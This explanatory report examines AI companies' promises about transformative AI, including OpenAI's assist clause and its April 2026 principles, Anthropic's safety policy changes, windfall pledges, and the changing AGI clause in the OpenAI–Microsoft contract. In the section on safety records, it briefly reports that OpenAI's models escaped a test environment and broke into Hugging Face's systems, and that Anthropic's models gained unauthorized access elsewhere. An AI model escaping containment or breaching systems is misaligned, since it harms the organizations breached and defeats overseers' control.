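# What AI companies have promised to do once transformative AI arrives

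## What the promises are and how to judge them

Several AI companies have said publicly what they will do if AI becomes powerful enough to transform society. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, promised in 2018 to stop competing with any careful rival that was about to build such AI first, and to help it instead. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, promised to pause its work if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Other promises concern money, such as a pledge to give away extreme profits, or power, such as a pledge to leave final decisions to a board that does not stand to profit. The companies made most of these promises well before they expected to act on them, and have since rewritten or dropped several.

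### Transformative AI and AGI

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined *transformative AI* for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The definition goes by effects: AI is transformative if it brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Karnofsky thought this left a great deal to judgement, so he added three more concrete cases, any one of which would count:

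- AI systems can do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- AI systems can perform, unaided and at about the cost of hiring people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other AI-centred technology becomes the main driver of the transition.

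He still called the result "far from precise". In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser writes that people who meet the phrase also tend to underestimate the scale of change it describes. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and the change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than the changes from the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or either world war.

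*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, roughly means AI that can match or exceed people at most valuable work. There is no standard definition, and each company's promises depend on its own. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Decoder noted that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft reportedly added a second condition, a profit of at least $100 billion.

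Transformative AI and AGI may not arrive together. Karnofsky pointed out that AI might transform the world through a few fields, such as scientific research, while lacking many human abilities. A promise that depends on AGI would then not take effect, even during the upheaval its drafters had in mind. A company could also announce AGI when the economy has changed little from the year before.

### Four kinds of pre-commitment

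A company makes a *pre-commitment* when it promises now what it will do after a *trigger*, the stated event or finding that makes the promise take effect. The classic example is Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast before the ship came within earshot of the Sirens because he knew he would want to steer towards them. In 2026 an Anthropic board member used the same image to explain that the company's new safety policy favoured flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast", as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

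The promises fall into four kinds:

- An *assist clause* commits a company to stop competing with another AI project and help it instead, as OpenAI's charter does for a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to AGI first.
- A profit-sharing promise commits a company to give away part of a *windfall*, meaning profits so large that it could earn them only through transformative AI; O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, drew up the best-known proposal.
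- A promise about control gives the final say to people without a profit motive, and OpenAI's *Our structure* describes one such arrangement, in which a nonprofit foundation appoints all the directors of the operating company and can replace them at any time.
- A *halt clause* commits a company to stop training or releasing a model that reaches a stated danger level before adequate safeguards are in place, which is what Anthropic undertook in the first version of its safety policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

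A single company can make several of these promises at once. When OpenAI set out to restructure itself, Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the plan, drew up a table of the safeguards at stake, including a cap on investors' profits, the nonprofit's ownership of any AGI, and the assist clause.

### Why promise so early

OpenAI stated one reason for its promise in its charter, where it wrote that it feared "late-stage AGI development becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". When two projects are both close to building AGI, each has a reason to skip safety tests, because the months it spends on them may let the other finish first. Much of that pressure goes away if the project that is behind has promised to join the one ahead. The promise has to be made early, because a project is unlikely to offer it once AGI is close.

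Some founders also worried that profit would distort companies' judgement, including their own company's. According to Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, OpenAI's founders set up a nonprofit because they believed that a commercial developer of AGI would harm the public. In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still described a nonprofit that could override for-profit interests and even cancel the company's obligations to shareholders if safety required it. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives".

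Recruitment is harder to document as a motive, since companies seldom cite it. But a promise of restraint has some value to a researcher who is worried about AI and can choose between employers. After Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, Mowshowitz complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Those decisions presumably included where to work.

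The promises are also meant for the wider public. *Democratising AI* (2023), a paper on what it would mean to spread the control and benefits of AI, says one aim of profit-sharing is to give AI companies a way to show their commitment to the common good. O'Keefe and colleagues likewise expected that signing their clause would send a "meaningful signal".

A company gives up little when it signs a promise of this sort, which is a large part of the appeal and also the main problem. Economists call a plan *time inconsistent* if it is best for the planner when announced but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. A company may make a promise sincerely and still prefer to do something else once the rewards are within reach and rivals are close behind.

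O'Keefe and colleagues show how much more a promise can cost when it comes due than when it is made. They imagine a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060 and owes $488 billion of it under their clause, every year from then on. Valued in 2019, with a 1% chance of ever earning so much and a discount rate of 10% a year, the promise costs about $650 million. They meant this to reassure directors, who could approve the pledge as ordinary corporate giving. It also means that the people who sign give up very little, while their successors would have to hand over one of the largest sums any company has ever paid.

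### Six questions to ask of a promise

A company's good intentions when it makes a promise are therefore weak evidence that it will keep the promise, so the wording matters more. Six questions cover most of what is important about the wording.

1. What triggers the promise? It could be a profit figure, a test result, a date, or only somebody's belief that the moment has come.
2. Who judges whether the trigger has occurred? A company that judges its own trigger also decides whether it owes anything.
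3. What must the company do? "Pause" might mean a year without new training runs, or a slightly later launch for one product.
4. Who benefits? A named fund can complain when the money fails to arrive. "Humanity" cannot.
5. Who can amend or waive the promise? OpenAI reworded its mission statement six times across nine annual tax filings, as Fortune (2026) counted. In OpenAI's *Our principles*, from April 2026, the company says it must be ready to update its positions, and undertakes only to be transparent about "when, how, and why" its principles change.
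6. What follows from a breach? The answer may be a lawsuit, an automatic penalty, the removal of directors, or a bad week in the press.

Suppose a company puts this invented sentence on its website:

> When we develop transformative AI, we will make sure that all of humanity shares in the benefits.

The promise takes effect only when the company decides that an event it has not defined has happened. It could then require anything from a free version of a chatbot to an enormous transfer of cash. It is meant to benefit everyone, so no particular person has a claim under it. The company can also delete the promise at any time without consequence.

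Here is the same promise in a form that an outsider could check:

> If our audited profit in any financial year exceeds 0.5% of gross world product, on the World Bank's latest figure, we will pay 20% of the profit above that line to the Commons Trust within 90 days of the audit. The trust will pay the money out in cash to the poorest tenth of the world's adults. An accounting firm that the trust selects will decide whether we have crossed the line. We may change these terms only with the written consent of every trustee, and no trustee may work for us or own our shares. If we pay late, we will owe a further 1% a month, and the trust may sue us for the whole sum.

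All six questions now have answers. O'Keefe and colleagues listed a similar requirement for a good profit-sharing formula, that it should be easy to determine whether a signatory has met its obligations. They also worried about loopholes and strategic accounting, and the rewritten promise makes it easier to see where those could occur. For example, the company might book its profits in an affiliate that never signed, or pile up costs in a good year.

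The checkable sentence is narrower than the vague one, because it covers only cash rather than every benefit of the technology. It would also do nothing about a company that became immensely powerful before it became immensely profitable.

### Credibility, specificity and enforceability

People who call a promise "strong" may mean any of three things. A promise is *specific* if its text defines in advance what would count as keeping it. It is *enforceable* if someone outside the company can compel the company to keep it, or penalize the company for failing to. It is *credible* if there is good reason to expect the company to keep it when the time comes.

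OpenAI's profit cap was specific but not very credible. *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes *The Economist*'s 2023 account of it. Investors could earn up to 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond that went to the nonprofit. But a rule change had already provided for the cap to rise by 20% a year from 2025, a rate that would double it in under four years.

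A duty can also be enforceable but specify almost nothing about what the company must do. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI's founders legally bound the nonprofit to put the public's interests ahead of investors'. Even if that is right and a state attorney general is willing to go to court over it, the court would still have to work out what the duty requires in the week after OpenAI builds AGI. Reasonable people would disagree about whether it means releasing the system, withholding it or giving it to someone else.

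A promise that cannot be enforced can still be credible if the company continues to want to keep it, though this is less common. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) presents a mathematical model of firms that compete to develop transformative AI and can first pledge to donate their windfall. Firms in the model joined the pledge more often when the competition was more dangerous, and they rarely wanted to withdraw even after learning how capable their rivals were. This is some reason to think such a pledge could last with little enforcement by the courts. But real firms, unlike those in the model, have investors, staff and founders who may want different things.

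### Who says that the moment has come

In practice, many of the promises take effect only once the people who made them believe the threshold has been crossed and are willing to say so. A company can therefore easily avoid keeping a promise, without changing it, by never declaring that the threshold has been crossed.

When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). The company did not officially call the model AGI (Horne, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here*). When reporters asked Brockman whether he was making a formal declaration, he answered that the term no longer had a contractual trigger attached to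 it and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account from The New Stack quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). He could probably speak so freely about AGI because no contract depended on the term anymore.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, then said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither he nor Brockman gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Anyone trying to hold a company to a promise about AGI would have had only a statement of belief to rely on, without any finding that AGI had been achieved.

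A company acting in good faith can also have trouble deciding when it has reached a threshold, because progress may be gradual. Each model is somewhat better than the last, and the evidence never changes enough on any one day to force a decision. Waiting for certainty means acting late, but acting on a forecast means that outsiders have to trust the forecaster. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how Anthropic acted on a forecast in November 2026, when it said it had met one of its own thresholds for the pace of AI progress based on what it expected from future models.

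## OpenAI's promise to stop competing and help a rival

OpenAI's promise to help a rival also depends on a forecast, in this case of how soon the rival will build AGI. In its charter, first published in April 2018 (Willison, 2026), OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that "comes close to building AGI" before OpenAI does. It left the specifics to "case-by-case agreements" but gave one example of a trigger: "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

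The promise fits the charter's description of OpenAI's mission, which OpenAI would consider fulfilled if its work helped someone else achieve safe and beneficial AGI. It is harder to reconcile with another passage, where OpenAI wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocating for good policy and safety would not be enough. A company that acts on this will seldom be far behind anyone. OpenAI (2025) quoted the line about the cutting edge in a May 2025 letter defending its restructuring plan to California's attorney general.

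### What each phrase leaves open

The charter does not define "value-aligned". The term most naturally means that the rival must share the charter's own aims, such as spreading the benefits of AGI to everyone and avoiding undue concentrations of power. It could be read strictly, to cover only projects controlled by a nonprofit, or loosely, to cover any lab whose leaders seem to mean well.

"Safety-conscious" is a weaker requirement than "safe" because it describes an attitude. A lab that sincerely worries about safety but has a poor safety record could arguably meet it.

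The words "before we do" can be read in two ways. The promise could apply whenever a rival is likely to build AGI first, even if OpenAI is only a few months behind, or only if the rival gets close while OpenAI is still some way off. The difference matters because OpenAI said it feared a race between projects late in AGI development, and on the second reading the promise would not cover two labs that are about equally close to AGI.

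OpenAI offered the two-year trigger only as an example of what a typical condition "might be," so a rival could meet it without obliging OpenAI to do anything. OpenAI also did not specify whose estimate of the rival's chances counts. Labs keep their strongest models and training plans private, so OpenAI would have to guess at those chances unless the rival chose to share that information.

"Case-by-case agreements" means the rival has to agree too. It might refuse, for instance because it does not want a competitor's staff to learn its methods.

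Nobody outside OpenAI helps decide whether a project meets these conditions. OpenAI's executives would presumably decide first, and the board of the nonprofit that controls the company could replace the company's directors if it disagreed. But nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of OpenAI's first year under its new structure.

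### The argument that OpenAI should already have stopped

In March 2026 a post on the blog mlumiste argued that OpenAI should stop competing because it had met the condition its own charter set for doing so. *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race*, a summary on the programming news site daily.dev, gives the post's two reasons. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had shortened his predictions for AGI to roughly two years, and leaderboards ranked OpenAI's flagship GPT models behind models from Anthropic and Google. The post was partly a jab at the gap between OpenAI's founding ideals and its commercial incentives, but the argument is worth taking literally.

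The example in the charter requires a bolder forecast than "roughly two years", if that phrase means an even chance that somebody builds AGI within two years. No single rival could then have a better-than-even chance, because its chance of success cannot be higher than the chance that anyone succeeds. Not For Private Gain quotes an earlier remark of Altman's that AGI "will probably get developed during this president's term", which ends in January 2029. Read literally, that remark amounts to a two-year forecast only from January 2027, and even then it is about the whole field, not a single rival.

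Altman's forecasts did get bolder. Not For Private Gain (2026) reported in an update on the restructuring that by September 2026 he was predicting OpenAI would have AGI, by his own standard and at least for internal use, before the end of the year. If he was right about the technology, the best rivals probably also had a better-than-even chance of building it within two years. But the promise covers only a project that gets close before OpenAI does, so a chief executive who believes OpenAI is ahead will not conclude that a rival has triggered it.

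The promise applies only if a rival comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, so it lapses once OpenAI has built AGI. Declaring AGI would therefore release OpenAI from this promise, even though it would trigger most others. Brockman believed in September that OpenAI had reached AGI, and if he was right, the promise has already lapsed.

The leaderboards are weaker evidence than the forecasts. LM Arena, one of the best known, ranks models by asking visitors which of two anonymous answers they prefer. These votes are some evidence of quality, but AGI in the charter's sense has to do most kinds of paid work, and a model can win many votes without being able to do even one job. Such leaderboards mostly cover models that companies have chosen to release. They also rank models against each other without measuring how close any of them is to AGI, and the ranking can change with the next release.

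Altman seems to have treated topping the rankings and building AGI as separate goals. According to Tangermann in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, he wanted OpenAI to be "at the top of things like LM arena" while he was reportedly setting AGI aside to deal with competitors. If a lab can climb the rankings by working less on AGI, a high rank is poor evidence that AGI is near.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI proposed a different measure in November 2026. It backed perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and called it its "closest approximation of model IQ". If every lab published its perplexity scores, outsiders could compare labs on a more stable measure than visitors' votes, but they would still need to know what score corresponds to AGI.

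The remaining question is whether either rival is value-aligned. Google has a weak claim to be, by the standards of OpenAI's founders. Not For Private Gain quotes a 2015 email in which Altman, writing about starting a new AI project, said it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first".

Anthropic has a better claim, since its founders came from OpenAI and shared many of the worries behind the charter. But in early 2026 the two companies were on opposite sides of a public dispute about values. Anthropic refused to give the US government unrestricted access to its AI for military use, and the government labelled it a supply chain risk. OpenAI signed its own deal with the Department of War on February 28, and some users boycotted ChatGPT in favour of Claude (Desmarais 2026, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*). Goldman (2026) saw the conflict as a sign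 of how much power over AI's future a few people hold. Each company could sincerely conclude that the other had the wrong values.

Safety records do not settle whether a rival qualifies for OpenAI's help either. In its September update, Not For Private Gain recounted how OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform, in an attack involving around 700 agents. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, though Not For Private Gain considered OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious. OpenAI would therefore have trouble dismissing Anthropic as careless, but it could say that nobody had yet earned the description "safety-conscious".

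The March argument does not show that OpenAI broke its promise, because it relies on a generous reading of the forecast and uses a popularity ranking to measure progress towards AGI. OpenAI could have responded by explaining how it judges whether a rival is close to building AGI, but it has given little public indication of how it views the promise.

### The principles of April 2026

On April 26, 2026, Altman published a post called *Our principles*. It lists five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. None of them includes a promise to stop competing with a rival or to help one.

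The passage closest to this promise comes under resilience. OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety or societal problems "before proceeding further with our work", but it does not commit to doing so. The trigger is also different, since it depends on an unsolved problem and would apply even if OpenAI were well ahead. Such collaboration could be valuable, and arguably more useful than a merger, but OpenAI could collaborate on safety while still competing.

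Altman also warned that the principles might conflict. He could imagine periods when OpenAI would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", which means giving users less freedom to protect society from AI's risks. The post has no rule for deciding when such a period has begun.

The new principles arguably give OpenAI a reason to refuse a merger. In the post, Altman worries mainly that a handful of companies will control superintelligence, and he promises to resist the consolidation of power. Handing OpenAI's resources to the leading lab would concentrate power in this way. The same tension was already in the 2018 charter, in which OpenAI promised both to assist the leader and to avoid concentrating power. The tension was easier to ignore then because OpenAI had much less to hand over.

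Altman's answer to the concentration of power is to give people access to AI. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* pointed out that he did not present a varied market of competing providers as the alternative to control by a few companies. Seven months later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30), Altman and Brockman were more explicit about competition, writing that it "drives progress" and helps to prevent a concentration of power. They proposed that all labs accept shared limits on AI's capabilities, so that a careful lab would not have to fall behind the others.

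### Whether the assist clause is still in force

Press coverage in April gave the impression that OpenAI had withdrawn the promise. Desmarais called the post an update to an existing document and reported under a subheading that OpenAI would no longer step aside. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described Altman as rewriting the company's principles.

OpenAI's April principles leave out the promise, but they are a separate document from the charter and do not say they replace it. The charter page was still online in August 2026 with the assist clause intact, and Not For Private Gain confirmed in September that the clause was still there.

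It is harder to say which document governs, because OpenAI has described both the April post and the charter as its working principles and has not publicly ranked them. In its June 2026 policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) wrote that five core principles guide its work, and linked to the April post. But in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which allowed OpenAI to restructure, OpenAI agreed that the public benefit corporation (PBC) that now runs its business would publish the charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission".

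The memorandum is the more formal of the two commitments, since a San Francisco court can hear disputes about it and neither party can end it alone. It commits OpenAI to "publish" the charter, which is a little weaker than adopting it, as Not For Private Gain reads the requirement. OpenAI could argue that it complies by keeping the page online. The memorandum also gives the charter's web address without attaching the text, so it is unclear whether OpenAI could edit the clause and still comply.

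The charter used to have a stronger legal position. When OpenAI set up a profit-making company in 2019, it announced that the company's main fiduciary obligation was to advance the charter's aims. The agreements that investors and employees signed stated prominently at the start that this obligation came first, even at the expense of their own financial stakes. *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a later operating agreement under which the charter's principles "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". According to Not For Private Gain, the attorneys general of California and Delaware could enforce this. The restructuring replaced that company with the public benefit corporation.

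### What helping a rival would involve

If OpenAI concluded that Anthropic was about to build AGI and that the promise applied, it would first have to decide what "stop competing" covers. Closing ChatGPT would leave its users without the service and cut off revenue that could pay for helping Anthropic. A more sensible reading is that OpenAI would stop training new frontier models but keep selling its existing ones, though these would still compete with Claude for customers.

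It could then offer several kinds of help:

- Staff would be among the most useful things to offer, but OpenAI cannot assign people to another employer. Researchers would have to agree to go, and those who own OpenAI shares would be helping to reduce their value.
- Computing power would let the rival run more safety tests as well as train faster. Much of OpenAI's supply comes through contracts with cloud companies, which may not allow another lab to take it over. Microsoft might well object to its data centres training a model for Google.
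- Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model. A rival with a better model might not need them, and every extra copy is one more that somebody could steal. OpenAI's unpublished research on safety might be worth more.

Investors would also be an obstacle. Microsoft owned 27% of OpenAI in early 2026, and employees and other investors also held large stakes, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* (2026). The nonprofit, whose board has the final say over the promise, held a stake worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain, and would probably lose much of that value if OpenAI stopped competing.

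Consent was already a problem in 2019, when Microsoft first invested. Dario Amodei, who was then at OpenAI, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, the first of which was to preserve the assist clause. Altman agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block any merger. Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled in a New Yorker account that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Tech Brew also described the provision as a veto over any merger under the clause. Microsoft and OpenAI have since revised their contract, but within about a year of publishing the promise, OpenAI had given an investor the power to block a merger, the most complete way of keeping that promise.

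The 2025 memorandum requires the nonprofit's written approval for any sale of the company's material assets. The nonprofit must also give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control. If the directors treat stepping aside as a safety decision, they must disregard shareholders' losses, because they may consider only the mission on safety and security issues. If they treat it as an ordinary business decision, they can also consider shareholders' interests. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not publicly described how it distinguishes the two.

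Antitrust law could be an obstacle even if everyone involved were willing. Anthropic was valued at $800 billion in April 2026, on a par with OpenAI according to Desmarais. Competition authorities could try to block a merger because it would remove one of the few companies able to build the most advanced models. A looser deal might be even riskier, since an agreement between two competitors that one will leave the market is among the clearest antitrust violations. OpenAI could reduce the legal risk by stopping without negotiating. But the charter envisages agreements, and without one OpenAI would have no say over how the rival used the extra time.

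Regulators may scrutinize help less if it stops short of a merger. The Nation's *The Antitrust Lessons of the OpenAI Saga* argued that Microsoft had gained influence over OpenAI through infrastructure and restrictive contracts without facing many of the legal consequences of a takeover. But Microsoft was mainly OpenAI's supplier and investor, and regulators would probably look harder at help between two direct competitors.

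### The case for the promise and the case against it

The best argument for the promise is that it let OpenAI tell staff and other labs that it cared more about how AGI turned out than about who built it, while giving up almost nothing in 2018. At least one senior employee, Amodei, took the promise very seriously, since he put it above every other safety demand he made.

There is also a case for keeping the promise vague. Nobody in 2018 knew what a project close to AGI would look like, so a precise trigger could have been met by a project that wasn't close. If OpenAI had tied the promise to a leaderboard, for example, it might have had to give its computers to a company that had only released a popular chatbot. A short statement of intent lets a board that wants to act on it judge when to do so.

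The argument against relying on the promise is that OpenAI did not say who would decide whether its conditions had been met, which rival it would help, or what specific steps it would take. A board that did not want to act could always decide that the other lab had the wrong values or was not close enough to building AGI, and outsiders could not point to any text that proved the board wrong. OpenAI would also have to keep the promise at the time when doing so required the largest sacrifice, and its investors, employees and nonprofit all have far more to lose than they did in 2018.

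The case against seems stronger, at least while OpenAI has no visible plan for carrying out the promise. OpenAI could make a plan without predicting which rival will lead. The plan could state who would assess a rival's progress and which contracts would prevent OpenAI from sharing computing power. OpenAI could also ask competition authorities in advance what kinds of help they would allow. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm in its first public report on its mission that the promise still stands, and to describe its preparations there. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not published that report.

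## The AGI clause in the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI made another early promise about AGI in a binding contract, unlike its promise to help a rival build AGI, which could not be enforced in court. When it licensed its technology to Microsoft in 2019, it excluded any AGI it might later build. Both companies had a lot of money at stake in what that exclusion meant. They rewrote it at least twice and dropped it in April 2026.

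### What OpenAI held back in 2019

When OpenAI (2019) announced a $1 billion investment from Microsoft that July, Brockman said that the company needed capital for computing power but did not want to change its focus by building a product. It would instead license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", and Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. He told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology".

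CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* reported in 2023 that, according to OpenAI's website, the nonprofit's board had the final say on when OpenAI had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms did not cover it. Microsoft could therefore build a business on everything OpenAI made before AGI, but would have no right to what came next. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, the clause was meant to keep potentially world-changing technology from ending up solely with one profit-driven company.

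The announcement and the contract described AGI differently. Brockman wrote of a system that could master more fields than any one person, with the combined skills of "Curie, Turing, and Bach". The 36-page contract used the charter's definition almost word for word, according to The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). A highly autonomous system could meet that definition by outperforming people at most paid work, yet lack the abilities Brockman described. Even the contract's definition is hard to apply. The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* asked whether anyone could measure a system's performance against it before the system was in real use, and pointed out that the economic value of many jobs is hard to define.

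Microsoft's executives probably thought they were giving up very little. Some of their emails became public through a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused it of abandoning its nonprofit mission, and GeekWire reviewed more than 200 of the court documents. In early 2018, Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, told colleagues that on a visit to OpenAI he "was not able to see any immediate breakthrough in AGI". Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, expected Microsoft to profit mainly through Azure, its cloud service, if OpenAI succeeded. The deal also gave Microsoft a more immediate benefit, the right to approve OpenAI's major decisions, including any change to its corporate structure.

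### The profit test

In January 2023 Microsoft announced a further $10 billion investment, and the new agreement reportedly tied AGI to a sum of money. Most public information about this financial test comes from the technology news site The Information and evidence in Musk's lawsuit.

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes The Information's first account, from December 2024, which said OpenAI would achieve AGI "only when" it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. A later report, summarized by The Decoder, described this as a second definition, "Sufficient AGI", which the companies had added to the original clause. Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that its AI could generate the investors' maximum profits, which came to $92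 billion for Microsoft alone.

On this second account, the board could rely on a forecast of profits instead of waiting for OpenAI to earn them. This mattered because OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*. But Microsoft had to approve the forecasting method, and it stood to lose its exclusive rights if the forecast was high enough.

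The test makes some sense as a commercial term. OpenAI had capped its investors' returns, so once a sum equal to the cap is reached, Microsoft has received everything it bargained for. But it is a poor test of AGI, because profits depend on prices and competition as well as on what a system can do. If three labs built AGI in the same year and undercut each other, perhaps none of their systems could earn $100 billion, even as they replaced a large part of the workforce.

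The profit threshold in the AGI test may also have been rising. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reported that a Microsoft memo from January 2023 gave the same $92 billion figure and applied the profit cap's 20% annual increases to it. If the AGI test followed the investors' entitlement, four such increases would have raised Microsoft's figure to about $191 billion. An expert witness for Musk put the total for all investors at $275 billion before any increases, so the threshold also depended heavily on whose profits the contract counted.

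It is unclear how much of the 2019 exception survived this agreement. OpenAI's website continued to describe AGI as outside Microsoft's licences. But Musk's lawyer said at the trial that the 2023 agreement had widened Microsoft's access to include AGI, and a source had told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030. GeekWire's account of the court documents agrees with the website that a declaration by the board would have cut Microsoft off from future models under the terms in force until October 2025. One possible explanation is that a declaration would have ended Microsoft's exclusivity but not all of its access, though this is a guess because the companies have not published the 2023 text.

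### Why Microsoft wanted to be rid of it

By 2025 the clause was a serious risk for Microsoft. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that Microsoft had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" by outsourcing much of its core AI development, GeekWire reported. According to The Decoder, the Wall Street Journal had reported that the contract barred Microsoft from developing its own AGI until 2030. If OpenAI declared AGI before then, Microsoft could have lost access to OpenAI's best technology while still barred from building a replacement. Fortune (2025) wrote that Microsoft was reportedly worried about a premature declaration, and that people saw OpenAI's power to declare AGI as possible leverage for changing or ending Microsoft's rights.

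The two chief executives disagreed about how close AGI was. Altman suggested that it was near, while Nadella dismissed such talk as "AGI hype" and proposed a different test, growth of 10% a year in the world economy. His test is about AI's effects, much like Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI. OpenAI could plausibly meet the contract's definition of AGI years before the world economy grew that fast. The negotiators discussed replacing "AGI" with "artificial superintelligence", which would have kept the clause but raised its threshold.

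Microsoft had leverage too, because OpenAI needed its approval to restructure. A funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the restructuring by the end of 2025, and up to $10 billion was at risk, according to The Verge's *OpenAI has an AGI problem*. OpenAI also wanted to reduce the share of revenue it owed Microsoft, which was reportedly 20%. Microsoft, which had no such deadline, wanted the clause removed and its rights extended past 2030. OpenAI initially refused to drop the clause.

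### A panel to verify AGI

Microsoft (2025) announced a non-binding memorandum with OpenAI on September 11, and the companies signed the final agreement in late October. The summary that OpenAI (2025) published on October 28 kept AGI as a trigger but changed who would confirm it and what would follow:

- OpenAI would still be the one to declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration.
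- Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 and would cover models made after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".
- Microsoft's rights to research, meaning the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models, would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first.
- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, though it would spread the payments over a longer period.
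- Microsoft's exclusive rights to the technology, and Azure's exclusive right to host OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models, would last until AGI.

If OpenAI had declared AGI in March 2027 and the panel had agreed that June, OpenAI could have stopped sharing new revenue with Microsoft, and other cloud providers could have offered OpenAI's API. Microsoft would have lost access to new research methods about three and a half years early. But it would have kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products for another five and a half years, including rights to the AGI itself once OpenAI turned it into a product. The contract no longer contained the central promise of 2019, that Microsoft's licence would stop at AGI.

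A small part of the AGI clause survived in the definition of research. OpenAI counted models "intended for internal deployment or research only" as research, so Microsoft's rights to them would have ended once AGI was verified. OpenAI could then have kept an AGI from Microsoft by never releasing it. The summary is not entirely clear on this, because it also lists model weights among the non-research items to which Microsoft keeps its rights.

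Microsoft gained the most on the AGI terms. It could pursue AGI alone or with others, which The Decoder called perhaps the biggest change for Microsoft. If it used OpenAI's technology for this before a declaration of AGI, it had to stay below a limit on computing power, which OpenAI said was far above what the leading models of the day had required. OpenAI also committed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. In return, OpenAI got Microsoft's consent to restructure, and with it the SoftBank money. Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts and allowed OpenAI to develop some products with other companies.

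The companies did not say who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use, as The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* noted. They also did not explain who would choose the experts. "Independent" could mean independent of both companies, or only that each company picked half the members. The public summary gives no deadline for a decision or procedure for a split vote.

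The lack of a definition of AGI was perhaps the most serious gap. The panel might have had to apply the 2019 wording, the profit test, or something new, and economists would be suited to different tests than machine learning researchers. In a joint podcast, Altman and Nadella made clear that even they did not share a definition or a timeline. The Decoder pointed out that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" that August, a few months before he agreed to terms that depended on it.

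Even a well-chosen panel would have given the public limited protection. Under the published terms, the panel would verify OpenAI's declarations of AGI, but not determine on its own initiative that OpenAI had built AGI. It could have stopped OpenAI from declaring AGI too early, which was Microsoft's worry, but it could have done nothing if OpenAI had built AGI without declaring it.

### A fixed date instead of a trigger

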